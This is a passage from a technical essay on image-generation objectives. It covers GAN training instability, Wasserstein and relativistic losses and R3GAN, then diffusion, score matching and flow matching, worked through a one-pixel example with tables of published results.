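Barnett's student dissertation, *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), proves a claim others had made, that against a fixed discriminator an optimal generator can ignore its noise and always output the image with the highest score. Against the one-pixel discriminator that gives white 0.36 and black 0.83, the generator's best response is to output only black. The best discriminator for that generator gives black 1/3 and white 1, so the generator's next best response is to output only white, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

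The value function does not reward this behaviour when the discriminator is perfect, because its only optimum is the data distribution. The problem comes from the order of optimisation. The proof requires the generator to improve against a discriminator that has already adapted, but actual training can behave as if the discriminator were fixed.

### The Wasserstein reply

Standard GAN training also gave researchers no curve that tracked image quality, so they had to look at the pictures to tell whether training was working. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, plotted an estimate of the JSD while a DCGAN learned to generate pictures of bedrooms. The pictures improved, but the estimate stayed constant or rose, often close to its maximum of 0.69. Plotting the generator's loss instead did not help.

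They solved this by measuring the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The generator that outputs ±0.99 is 0.01 from the data. For the one that outputs white 90% of the time, 0.4 of the probability has to move from white to black, a distance of 2, so it scores 0.8. The closer generator now gets the lower value. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the distance changes continuously with the weights of a typical generator, while the JSD can jump.

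Computing the distance directly is intractable, but it has an equivalent form:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)],$$

where $f$ may be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. A second network, called the critic, takes the role of $f$. It outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. For the ±0.99 generator, the best critic is $f(x) = |x|$, which gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Its slope at the generator's outputs is a full 1 even though the gap is tiny, so the signal doesn't vanish as the critic improves.

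To limit the critic's slope, Arjovsky and colleagues kept its weights between −0.01 and 0.01, and updated the critic five times for each generator update. Their estimate of the Wasserstein distance fell as the bedroom pictures improved. When they removed batch normalisation, which stabilises training, from the DCGAN generator and made all its layers equally wide, the standard GAN failed to learn but the Wasserstein GAN still produced pictures. They saw no mode collapse in any Wasserstein run.

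"Wasserstein GAN" also acknowledges its method's faults, calling weight clipping "a clearly terrible way" to limit the critic's slope. The scale of the loss depends on the critic's design, so the loss can't be used to compare models with different critics. Training also sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or with optimisers that use momentum.

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping the critic's weights pushed most of them to the two ends of the allowed range and limited the critic to very simple functions. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. They measured the critic's slope at random points on straight lines between real and generated images, and added ten times $(\text{slope} - 1)^2$ to the critic's loss.

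Gulrajani and colleagues then trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small ImageNet pictures with both methods. The standard GAN reached an Inception Score above 5 with 42 of the designs, and the gradient penalty version did so with 189. For scores above 7, the counts were 6 and 109. They noted that they had designed the set to show where their method works, so these figures probably overstate its advantage. When both methods used equivalent networks, their pictures were about equally good. The improvement was in learnability, which let researchers use networks that had previously failed, including one with 101 layers.

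The Wasserstein distance was probably not the reason for this improvement. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) concluded that the critic's loss does not meaningfully approximate the distance, and that better approximations give worse images. Estimating the distance between whole distributions would take impractically large batches, and minimizing the distance between small batches leads to the wrong optimum.

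An image of two independent black-or-white pixels shows why. Suppose black and white are 2 units apart, and the loss is the straight-line distance between one generated image and one real image. A perfect generator matches both pixels a quarter of the time (distance 0), misses one half the time (distance 2), and misses both a quarter of the time (distance 2.83), for an average of about 1.71. A generator that always outputs two grey pixels scores better, because its distance is always 1.41. This is the same averaging problem that squared error has. Stanczuk and colleagues found the effect on larger batches too, where blurry cluster centres scored better than real samples. They argued that the method works because the penalty keeps the critic smooth, which also helps GANs not based on the Wasserstein distance.

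### Does a better adversarial loss make better images?

By 2017 there were many GAN variants, usually tested with different networks and different amounts of tuning. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of them and a variational autoencoder on four data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They used the same network design throughout, except where a variant required another kind of discriminator. For each method and data set, they tried 100 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, then retrained the best one 50 times from different random starting weights. In a smaller test, they tried 50 combinations from narrow ranges that had worked well on the clothing data. Repeating all the experiments would take almost seven years on one graphics processor.

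The table gives the average FID over the retrainings for five of the methods, leaving out outlying runs. Lower is better.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax loss | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating loss | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein, clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
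| Variational autoencoder | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN of 2014. They concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that gains may come more from computation than from new algorithms. A weak method could beat a good one if it received much more tuning.

Their own figures are more favorable to the Wasserstein GAN than this conclusion. With clipped weights, it had a lower average than the non-saturating GAN on all four data sets. The MNIST difference is well within the noise, and the CIFAR-10 difference is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, but the 14-point gap on faces is large. But the advantage depended on searching for settings separately on each data set. In the test that used less computation, the non-saturating GAN's settings carried over well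 from clothing to other data, while the Wasserstein GAN's did not.

The variational autoencoder did worse than all seven GANs on every data set, and on CIFAR-10 its FID was more than twice that of the non-saturating GAN. Switching from the variational bound to an adversarial objective therefore mattered much more than switching between adversarial objectives. This supports the claim that reframing helped, but the comparison used only one modest network design, which resembled DCGAN and so may have suited GANs. Lucic and colleagues warned that differences between GANs might grow with larger networks and harder data.

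### A modern loss and a modern network

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued that unstable training had kept GAN design from advancing, so popular GANs still resembled DCGAN from 2015 while diffusion models had adopted newer components. They tested a model, R3GAN, that combines a newer adversarial loss with two penalties and a modern convolutional network.

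The loss builds on an idea from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, where the discriminator estimates whether a real image is more realistic than a generated one, instead of judging each image alone. For a real image $x$ and a generated image $G(z)$, with raw scores $s$, the quantity is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s(x) - s(G(z)))}\right).$$

The discriminator is trained to lower the loss, and the generator is trained to raise it. In a standard GAN, the generator can move all its images just past a single boundary between "real" and "generated", which leads to mode collapse. Pairing each generated image with a real one keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't succeed by crowding its images into one place.

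Huang and colleagues proved that training with this loss alone does not always converge. They added two penalties on the squared slope of the discriminator, $R_1$ at real images and $R_2$ at generated ones. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat, or it will push the generator away from that solution. With either penalty, training provably converges if it starts close enough to the solution. The proof doesn't cover training from random weights, where they found they needed both penalties.

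To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers used a data set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image and counted how many kinds a small network learned to produce. The standard GAN in this experiment used the original log loss.

| Loss | Kinds produced | KL divergence from the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN, $R_1$ only | training failed | – |
| Relativistic, $R_1$ only | training failed | – |
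| Standard GAN, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.08 |

The second penalty made training stable, and the relativistic pairing stopped the mode collapse. Both changes were to the loss, and the network was the same in all four runs.

The results for image quality were different. Huang and colleagues started with StyleGAN2, a leading GAN design, and changed it in stages. They trained each version on 256-by-256-pixel photographs of faces until the discriminator had processed 5 million real images.

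| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 with its special features removed | 12.46 |
| The same network with the new loss | 11.65 |
| Plus a general modernisation of the network | 9.95 |
| Plus modern building blocks | 7.05 |

FID fell by 5.4 points from the stripped version to the final one. The new loss accounts for 0.8 of these points, or 15%, and the network changes account for the other 85%. The generator also grew by about a fifth, from 18.9 to 23.1 million weights, so a small part of the improvement from the network changes may be due to its larger size.

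The split probably understates the loss's contribution. Huang and colleagues changed the loss first and said that its stability allowed them to modernise the network. They did not report results for the modern face network with the old loss. If that combination had failed to train, the network's gains would have depended on the new loss, much as the discriminator of Isola and colleagues helped one network and hurt another. Such a failure is plausible because, in the tests on the 1,000 kinds of image, a standard loss with only $R_1$, as in StyleGAN, diverged on a network without normalisation layers.

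After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 2.09. EDM, a strong diffusion model from 2022, scored 2.23 and needed 79 passes through its network per image, while R3GAN needs one. Some newer methods also generate an image in one pass, without a discriminator.

Another GAN, StyleGAN-XL, had a lower FID of 1.52 on the same ImageNet task, but its discriminator includes a classifier already trained on ImageNet. FID also uses such a classifier, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that using one in the discriminator lowers the score without making the pictures look better to people.

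R3GAN still falls slightly short of many diffusion models on variety. Its recall, an estimate of how much of the real data's diversity a model covers, was 0.59 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models and 0.48 for BigGAN-deep, an earlier GAN. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text. They also left out attention layers, which are common in diffusion models, so both the loss and the network may have room to improve.

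## The denoising objective: generation as a series of regressions

A GAN avoids blurry averages by replacing squared error with a trained discriminator. Diffusion models keep squared error, the loss that made grey the best guess for the one-pixel data, but change the task. The network receives a training image with added noise and estimates the original, so it never has to produce an image from nothing.

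Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took the idea from non-equilibrium statistical physics, which studies systems while they are changing. A computer adds random noise to a training image in small steps until only noise remains. A network learns to reverse each step, and running the learned reversals on pure noise makes a new image. This turns estimating a probability distribution into regression on the means and spreads of a long series of bell curves.

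### Adding noise

Let $x_0$ be a training image whose pixel values run from −1 to +1. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds fresh noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t.$$

Every entry of $\epsilon_t$ is an independent draw from a standard bell curve, and the small number $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step $t$ adds. The shrinking keeps the spread of the pixel values steady, because values with variance 1 still have variance $(1-\beta_t)+\beta_t = 1$ afterwards. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Its model, often called DDPM, made diffusion competitive with GANs.

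The computer doesn't have to run the steps one by one. Write $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$. After two steps, the original image has shrunk by a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2}$, and the two lots of noise add up to one bell curve with variance $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1) + (1-\alpha_2) = 1-\alpha_1\alpha_2$. The pattern continues, so with $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$s up to step $t$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

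A single operation therefore produces a training image at any noise level. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image at level 500 is 0.28 times the original plus 0.96 times the noise. At level 1,000, the original is multiplied by only 0.006.

Reversing a step is harder, and it depends on the steps being small. If one huge step had turned the one-pixel data straight into noise, the value before it would have been either −1 or +1, so its distribution given the noisy value would have two separate peaks and no bell curve would fit it. After a small step, the previous value must lie close to the current one, and its distribution is nearly a bell curve. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues relied on a 1949 result by William Feller that, as the steps shrink, the reversal takes the same mathematical form as the forward step. The network then has to predict only the mean of each reverse step, and perhaps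 its spread.

The same reasoning works for noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. For sequences of zeros and ones, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues flipped bits at random and trained a network to output the probability of each flip in reverse. Their training sequences had a pulse at every fifth position, and the sequences the model generated were identical to them. The drawback of this generality is that generation takes many steps, and the network has to run once for each.

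### A bound made of single steps

The generating process starts from pure noise and takes $T$ learned reverse steps. Computing the probability it gives a photograph would require adding up the probabilities of every sequence of noisy images that could end in that photograph, which is as intractable as finding every noise input that a GAN's generator would turn into it.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues averaged only over sequences made by adding noise to the photograph itself. For each sequence, they divided its probability under the generating process by its probability under the noising process. The average of these ratios is exactly the photograph's probability. Training needs the logarithm of that average, which is never smaller than the average of the ratios' logarithms. A computer can estimate this lower bound from a few sequences.

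This is the same kind of lower bound as in a variational autoencoder, with the noising process as the encoder. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues noted that training an encoder can be particularly difficult, but here the encoder is a fixed procedure. They still learned the amounts of noise $\beta_t$, whereas Ho and colleagues fixed those too.

In the form that Ho and colleagues used, the bound on the loss is

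$$-\log p(x_0) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x_T|x_0)\,\|\,p(x_T)\big) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big) - \log p_\theta(x_0|x_1)\Big].$$

Here $q$ describes the noising process and $p_\theta$ the network's reverse steps. The first term compares a fully noised image with pure noise. It contains no weights, and on the schedule above it is about 0.00001 bits per dimension. The last term covers the final step to exact pixel values. The rest is a sum of 999 comparisons, each involving one reverse step, so training can pick one at random for each image. The normalising constant is no longer a problem, because every factor is a bell curve whose constant is given by a formula.

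### A target that is known only during training

The sum contains $q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)$, the distribution of the previous image given the current one *and* the clean original. This is a single bell curve, whose mean is a weighted sum of the two:

$$\tilde\mu_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,x_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\beta_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}, \qquad b_t = \frac{(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

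At level 500 the mean is about 0.003 times the clean image plus 0.994 times the noisy one, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each step moves the image only slightly towards the original.

When the computer generates a new image, there is no clean original, so it needs the distribution of the previous image given only the current one. Nobody can calculate this distribution because it averages over every image that could have been the source, weighted by the unknown data distribution. Training instead uses the distribution given both the current image and the clean original, which is easy to calculate. This works because a model trained with squared error learns to predict the average of the possible answers, which is also why squared error failed at image generation.

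Let $c$ be a target that the computer works out with the help of the clean image, such as the mean $\tilde\mu_t$. Let $u(x_t)$ be the average of $c$ over all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$. For any network output $f(x_t)$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_t)-c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_t)-u(x_t)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|u(x_t)-c\|^2.$$

Expanding the square also gives a cross term, but it is zero because $c-u$ averages to zero for every $x_t$. The second part does not contain the network. So regression on the known target $c$ has the same gradients, and the same best answer, as regression on the unknown target $u$. Generation needs $u$, the mean of the true reverse step. The KL divergences in the bound reduce to this kind of regression because the divergence between two bell curves of equal fixed spread is the squared distance between their means, up to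 a scale factor.

The one-pixel data show the averaging at work. Dividing a noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ puts it in the form $x = x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise relative to the image. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, $\sigma$ passes 1 near level 259 and reaches 157 at the end. If $x_0$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, Bayes' rule gives odds of $e^{2x/\sigma^2}$ to 1 that a noisy value $x$ came from white. The average of the possible originals, which is the best denoiser $D$, is therefore

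$$D(x,\sigma) = P(\text{white}) - P(\text{black}) = \tanh(x/\sigma^2).$$

Suppose $x = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$. The odds are $e$ to 1 that the original was white, so it was white (+1) with probability 0.73 and black (−1) with probability 0.27. The average loss for a guess $a$ is $(a-0.46)^2 + 0.79$, so the best guess is 0.46. Every training target is either +1 or −1, but gradient descent on the squared error finds their average. Even a perfect denoiser therefore has an average loss of 0.79 here.

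### Score matching

Another line of work arrived at the same regression through the score, the gradient of the log-density, which points towards more probable images. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) proposed fitting a model by matching its score to that of the data. This doesn't require computing the model's normalising constant, because the score doesn't depend on it.

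The data's score is unknown, however. Hyvärinen removed it with integration by parts. For a single pixel and a model score $\psi$,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\psi(x)-\psi_{\text{data}}(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\psi'(x) + \tfrac12\psi(x)^2\big] + \text{constant},$$

and a computer can estimate the right-hand side from examples alone. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the score is $-(x-\mu)/v$. The expression is then lowest when $\mu$ and $v$ equal the mean and variance of the data, which is also the maximum-likelihood answer. In simulations with four variables, the error shrank towards zero as the sample grew to 16,000, though it stayed slightly above that of maximum likelihood. Hyvärinen also learned 200 filters from 8-by-8-pixel patches of photographs, a case where the constant was unknown.

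The theorem is harder to apply to whole photographs. The term $\psi'$ stands for one derivative per pixel value, or 196,608 for a 256 by 256 colour image, and an ordinary network needs a separate pass to compute each one. The theorem also assumes that the data have a smooth density, and a pixel that is always exactly black or white has none.

Adding noise solves both problems, as Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders*. Noisy data always have a smooth density. Given the clean image, the noisy version follows a bell curve centred on it, and the network can regress on that curve's score, $(x_0 - x)/\sigma^2 = -\epsilon/\sigma$. Holderrieth, Xu and Jaakkola (2024), in *Hamiltonian Score Matching and Generative Flows*, state that this denoising loss equals the loss against the true score of the noisy data plus a constant. Lecture notes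 from the University of Washington finish the proof, which repeats the conditional-target argument, by completing a square. The term this adds, the squared length of the conditional score, doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the best network is unchanged.

Averaging the conditional scores over the possible originals also ties the score to the denoiser:

$$\text{score}(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

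For the pixel at 0.5 with $\sigma = 1$, the score is −0.04, a faint pull towards grey.

Holderrieth and colleagues mention two drawbacks of the method. The network learns the score of the noisy data, so the method is poorly suited to applications that need the original distribution. The target also varies greatly between draws of noise, which lengthens training.

In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon trained one network to estimate the score at many noise levels, an approach that Lai and colleagues trace back to Boltzmann machines and other models with unnormalised probabilities. The one-pixel data suggest why a single level isn't enough. At $\sigma = 0.1$, nearly all noisy values lie within 0.3 of black or white, so the network gets almost no examples from the region between them, where a sampler that starts from noise may well be. At $\sigma = 1$, examples fall all over that region, but the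 network learns the score of a very blurred version of the data. With a range of levels, a sampler can use the scores for high noise first and those for low noise later.

### Flow matching

Flow matching, which Yaron Lipman and colleagues introduced in 2022, drops the language of noise removal and treats generation as movement. It draws a straight line from each training image to a random noise image,

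$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

with time $t$ running from 0 (image) to 1 (noise). Along this line the velocity is always $\epsilon - x_0$. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and regresses on that velocity. To generate an image, the computer starts from noise and follows the learned velocities backwards in time.

Many lines can cross at one point, each with its own velocity, but the network receives only the point. Training with squared error makes it predict the average of those velocities, which is the target that matters by the argument above. If every point moves at the average velocity for its position, the points pass through the same distributions as they would along the straight lines, ending at the data distribution.

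The individual paths do change, though. *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, illustrates this with data at just two points, much like the single pixel. The training lines are all straight, but the sampler's paths curve sharply as each one turns towards one point or the other. Straight training lines therefore do not by themselves allow the sampler to take fewer steps.

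Flow matching and diffusion turn out to be one method in two notations. Lai and colleagues show this with a line of algebra. Any noising recipe $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$ (where $\alpha_t$ now stands for whatever multiplies the image) can be rewritten as

$$x_t = (\alpha_t+\sigma_t)\,\big[(1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,\epsilon\big], \qquad \tau = \frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t+\sigma_t}.$$

The expression in brackets is the point at time $\tau$ on the flow-matching line. A diffusion model's noisy image is therefore a flow-matching point with a different time variable and rescaled pixel values. The pixel at 0.5 with $\sigma = 1$ corresponds to $\tau = ½$ and a value of 0.25.

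### Four outputs, one denoiser

The network may output the clean image, the noise, the score or the velocity. The noisy image mixes the clean image and noise in known proportions, so an estimate of one gives the other by subtraction, and the score and velocity can be computed from those two. The table below gives the conversions, with hats marking estimates and primes marking rates of change over time. Its last column continues the example of the pixel at 0.25 halfway along its line, where $\alpha_t = \sigma_t = ½$.

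| Output | How to get it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image $\hat x_0$ | the denoiser's estimate | 0.46 |
| Noise $\hat\epsilon$ | $(x_t - \alpha_t\hat x_0)/\sigma_t$ | 0.04 |
| Score | $-\hat\epsilon/\sigma_t$ | −0.08 |
| Velocity | $\alpha_t'\,\hat x_0 + \sigma_t'\,\hat\epsilon$, here $\hat\epsilon - \hat x_0$ | −0.42 |

The four training losses have the same best answer, but they penalise the same mistake differently. The squared error in the noise is $(\alpha_t/\sigma_t)^2$ times the squared error in the clean image. With one part noise to ten parts image, a mistake about the clean image therefore counts 100 times as much in the noise loss as in the clean-image loss. Lai and colleagues conclude that choosing an output amounts to choosing a loss weighting, at least in theory.

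It also changes the size of the numbers the network must produce. On the one-pixel data, the mean square of the score target is $1/\sigma_t^2$, which grows without limit as the noise disappears. For the flow-matching velocity, it is 2 at every time. Lai and colleagues consider this constancy an advantage of velocity, but add that it does not guarantee better images.

### The noise-prediction loss

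Ho and colleagues chose the noise. In the variational bound, each term is the squared distance between the known mean $\tilde\mu_t$ and the network's mean $\mu_\theta$, divided by twice the variance of the reverse step. They kept that variance, $s_t^2$, fixed. Solving the mixing formula for the clean image gives $x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and putting this into $\tilde\mu_t$ leaves

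$$\tilde\mu_t = \frac{x_t - g_t\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad g_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The network already has $x_t$ as its input, so the noise $\epsilon$ is the only unknown. Ho and colleagues gave the network's mean the same form, with the network's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ in place of $\epsilon$. The $x_t$ parts then cancel, and each term of the bound becomes

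$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\beta_t^2}{2s_t^2\,\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2\right].$$

They then threw away the factor in front and trained on the plain squared error,

$$L_{\text{simple}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\big)\big\|^2,$$

with the noise level $t$ drawn at random. If $s_t^2 = \beta_t$, one of the two variances they tried, the factor is about 50 times larger at level 2 than at level 500. Dropping it moves the emphasis away from nearly clean images, and Ho and colleagues found that this gave better pictures.

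Up to that factor, the loss is also denoising score matching at many noise levels, since the conditional score is the noise divided by $-\sigma$. Ho and colleagues regarded this equivalence as one of their main contributions. Diffusion training started from a bound on the likelihood and score matching from a way to avoid the normalising constant, but both led to the same regression.

### The training and sampling loops

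Training repeats five operations:

1. Take an image from the training set.
2. Pick a noise level between 1 and 1,000 at random.
3. Draw a noise image and mix it with the training image in the proportions for that level.
4. Give the network the mixture and the level, and have it estimate the noise image.
5. Change the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the noise that went in.

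One network, a U-Net like the one that Isola and colleagues used, handles all 1,000 noise levels. Training uses no labels and generates no images.

Sampling starts from a noise image and counts down from level 1,000 to level 1. At each level the network estimates the noise, and the computer calculates

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - g_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + s_t z,$$

where $g_t$ is the same factor as in the formula for the mean, and $z$ is fresh noise, except at the last level, where $z$ is zero. At level 500 the computer subtracts about 1% of the estimated noise, enlarges the result by half a percent, and adds new noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

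Each sampling step adds fresh noise because the network supplies only the mean of the previous image, while the true reverse step also has a spread. Without that noise, this formula would give images with too little variation for the next noise level, and the network would receive inputs unlike those it saw in training. The loop resembles Langevin dynamics, a method from physics that Song and Ermon used for sampling, which repeatedly moves a point a short way along the score and then adds a random push.

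### From a grey guess to a white pixel

Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a sampler that adds no new noise as it runs and works with the same trained network. They noticed that the loss depends only on how a noisy image relates to its clean original, not on the route between noise levels. A sampler can therefore take other routes, including ones that skip most of the levels. At each step, theirs estimates the clean image and the noise, then remixes them in the proportions for a lower noise level.

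For an image in the form $x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, a move from noise level $\sigma$ down to $\sigma'$ is a weighted average of the current image and the denoiser's estimate:

$$x' = \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,x + \left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right)D(x,\sigma).$$

When the noise level halves, the new pixel value is midway between the old value and the estimate. The table shows the one-pixel example, starting from 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$.

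| Noise level $\sigma$ | Pixel value $x$ | Denoiser's estimate $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

The first estimate, 0.46, is the kind of compromise that made plain regression fail. The sampler moves halfway to it, to 0.48, instead of outputting it, and then estimates again at a lower noise level. With less noise, a value of 0.48 is much stronger evidence for white, so the next estimate is 0.96, and the one after that rounds to 1.00. Each estimate is an average over the originals that are still possible, and fewer remain possible as the noise falls.

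The pixel briefly moves the wrong way because at $\sigma = 1$ the noisy versions of black and white overlap so much that the most probable noisy value is grey. By $\sigma = 0.5$ the density has two peaks, and the score at 0.48 points towards white.

Removing all the noise in one step would bring the old failure back. A single step from $\sigma = 1$ to 0 gives 0.46. From the highest noise level, where $\sigma$ is 157, a typical starting value gives an estimate within about 0.01 of zero, which is mid-grey.

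Starting at −0.5 reverses the signs of the pixel values in the table and ends at black. Since no step changes the pixel's sign, positive starting noise leads to white and negative noise to black, each half the time. The perfect one-pixel generator does the same, but its jump at zero gave no gradient for training. Here each denoiser is a smooth function that a network can learn, and applying several in a row approximates the jump, more sharply with more and smaller steps. The random sampler of Ho and colleagues reaches the same distribution in a different way. From 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$, an ideal version would end at white 73% of the time and at black 27%, the same odds that Bayes' rule gave.

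Flow matching gives the same result. The pixel is at 0.25 at time ½, with velocity −0.42. Noise level 0.5 corresponds to time ⅓, so the sampler moves back in time by ⅙ and arrives at 0.25 + 0.42/6 ≈ 0.32. Multiplying by 1.5 to return to the diffusion form gives 0.48 again.

### Compared with the adversarial game

In a GAN, each network's task depends on the other's current weights, so the generator's loss function changes as the discriminator trains. In denoising, there is only one network, and the target for each training example is fixed once the computer draws the noise. For the one-pixel data at a given noise level and noisy value, the loss is a parabola in the network's output, so it has a single minimum. A GAN generator on the same data can cycle between all black and all white indefinitely. The denoising loss is still a complicated function of the weights, and gradient descent can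 do badly on it, but the task is ordinary regression, which researchers know how to train. Song and colleagues contrast this with GANs, which need very specific choices of optimiser and network to stay stable.

The denoising loss also penalizes mode collapse. It is an average over real images, so every training image that the network denoises poorly raises it. On the one-pixel data at $\sigma = 1$, a denoiser that always outputs white has an average loss of 2, against about 0.45 for the best denoiser. A GAN generator's loss is an average over its own images, so a kind of image that it never makes adds nothing to the loss directly.

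Denoising does well on the three conditions for a successful reframing. A computer can calculate the loss by mixing an image with noise and comparing two lists of numbers, and gradient descent makes steady progress. The optimum is also right if the steps are small and training images are unlimited, though with a finite set the exact optimum would copy the training images. However, diffusion needs many passes to generate an image, while a GAN needs only one. Song and colleagues timed both on an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics processor, generating 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The GAN took less than a minute and the 1,000-step diffusion model about 20 hours, or 1.4 seconds per image. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, they estimated that diffusion would take nearly 1,000 hours, or over a minute per image.

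Their own sampler was 10 to 50 times faster than the original loop, with a small loss in quality. Even with a fiftyfold speed-up, generating the small images would take 24 minutes, more than 20 times as long as with the GAN. Generating a sample usually takes dozens to hundreds of network passes, according to the ICLR post.

Researchers have largely accepted that tradeoff. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2025) calls diffusion and flow matching models the workhorses of modern generative AI. A 2026 tutorial by Lai and colleagues describes diffusion as a central paradigm in computer vision, used to edit pictures and to generate both single images and video.

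## Same objective, different results: weighting, prediction target and network

The denoising objective did not produce good pictures straight away. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published it in 2015, but Ho and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality images. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues scored their CIFAR-10 model only by likelihood. On handwritten digits, their model had an estimated log-likelihood of 317 bits, slightly below the original GAN's 325 bits (which Goodfellow and colleagues reported as 225 nats). The 2020 model had an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, better than most published models of any kind.

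Several things changed between the two papers.

| | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Convolutions at several scales, added together | U-Net with attention layers, 35.7 million weights |
| Noise schedule | Learned | Fixed |
| Network output | Mean and variance of each reverse step | The noise in the image |
| Loss | Full likelihood bound | Squared error with the same factor at every noise level |
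| Training | Compute not reported | 10.6 hours on hardware similar to eight V100 graphics processors |

Both papers used 1,000 noise levels for most images, so the number of steps doesn't explain the gap. The schedule probably doesn't either, because Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues noted that a fixed one seemed to work as well as a learned one. The settings in the other rows all changed at once, along with some smaller ones. For example, Ho and colleagues randomly switched off a tenth of the network's units during training, and got poorer images without this. They chose most of their settings by checking image quality on CIFAR-10, so quality scores influenced the design even though they were not the training objective.

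Song and Ermon's 2019 score-matching model had already used a loss weighting similar to Ho and colleagues', and it reached an FID of 25.32 on CIFAR-10. Ho and colleagues attributed their better images to a different network, to inputs that kept a constant spread as the noise grew, to a noising process that erased the image almost completely, and to sampling steps derived from the noise schedule instead of set by hand.

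### One network, several losses

Ho and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time. They kept the U-Net and changed what it predicted and the loss used to train it. A higher Inception Score is better.

| Network output | Loss | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the reverse step | Full bound, learned variances | 7.28 | 23.69 |
| Mean of the reverse step | Full bound, fixed variances | 8.06 | 13.22 |
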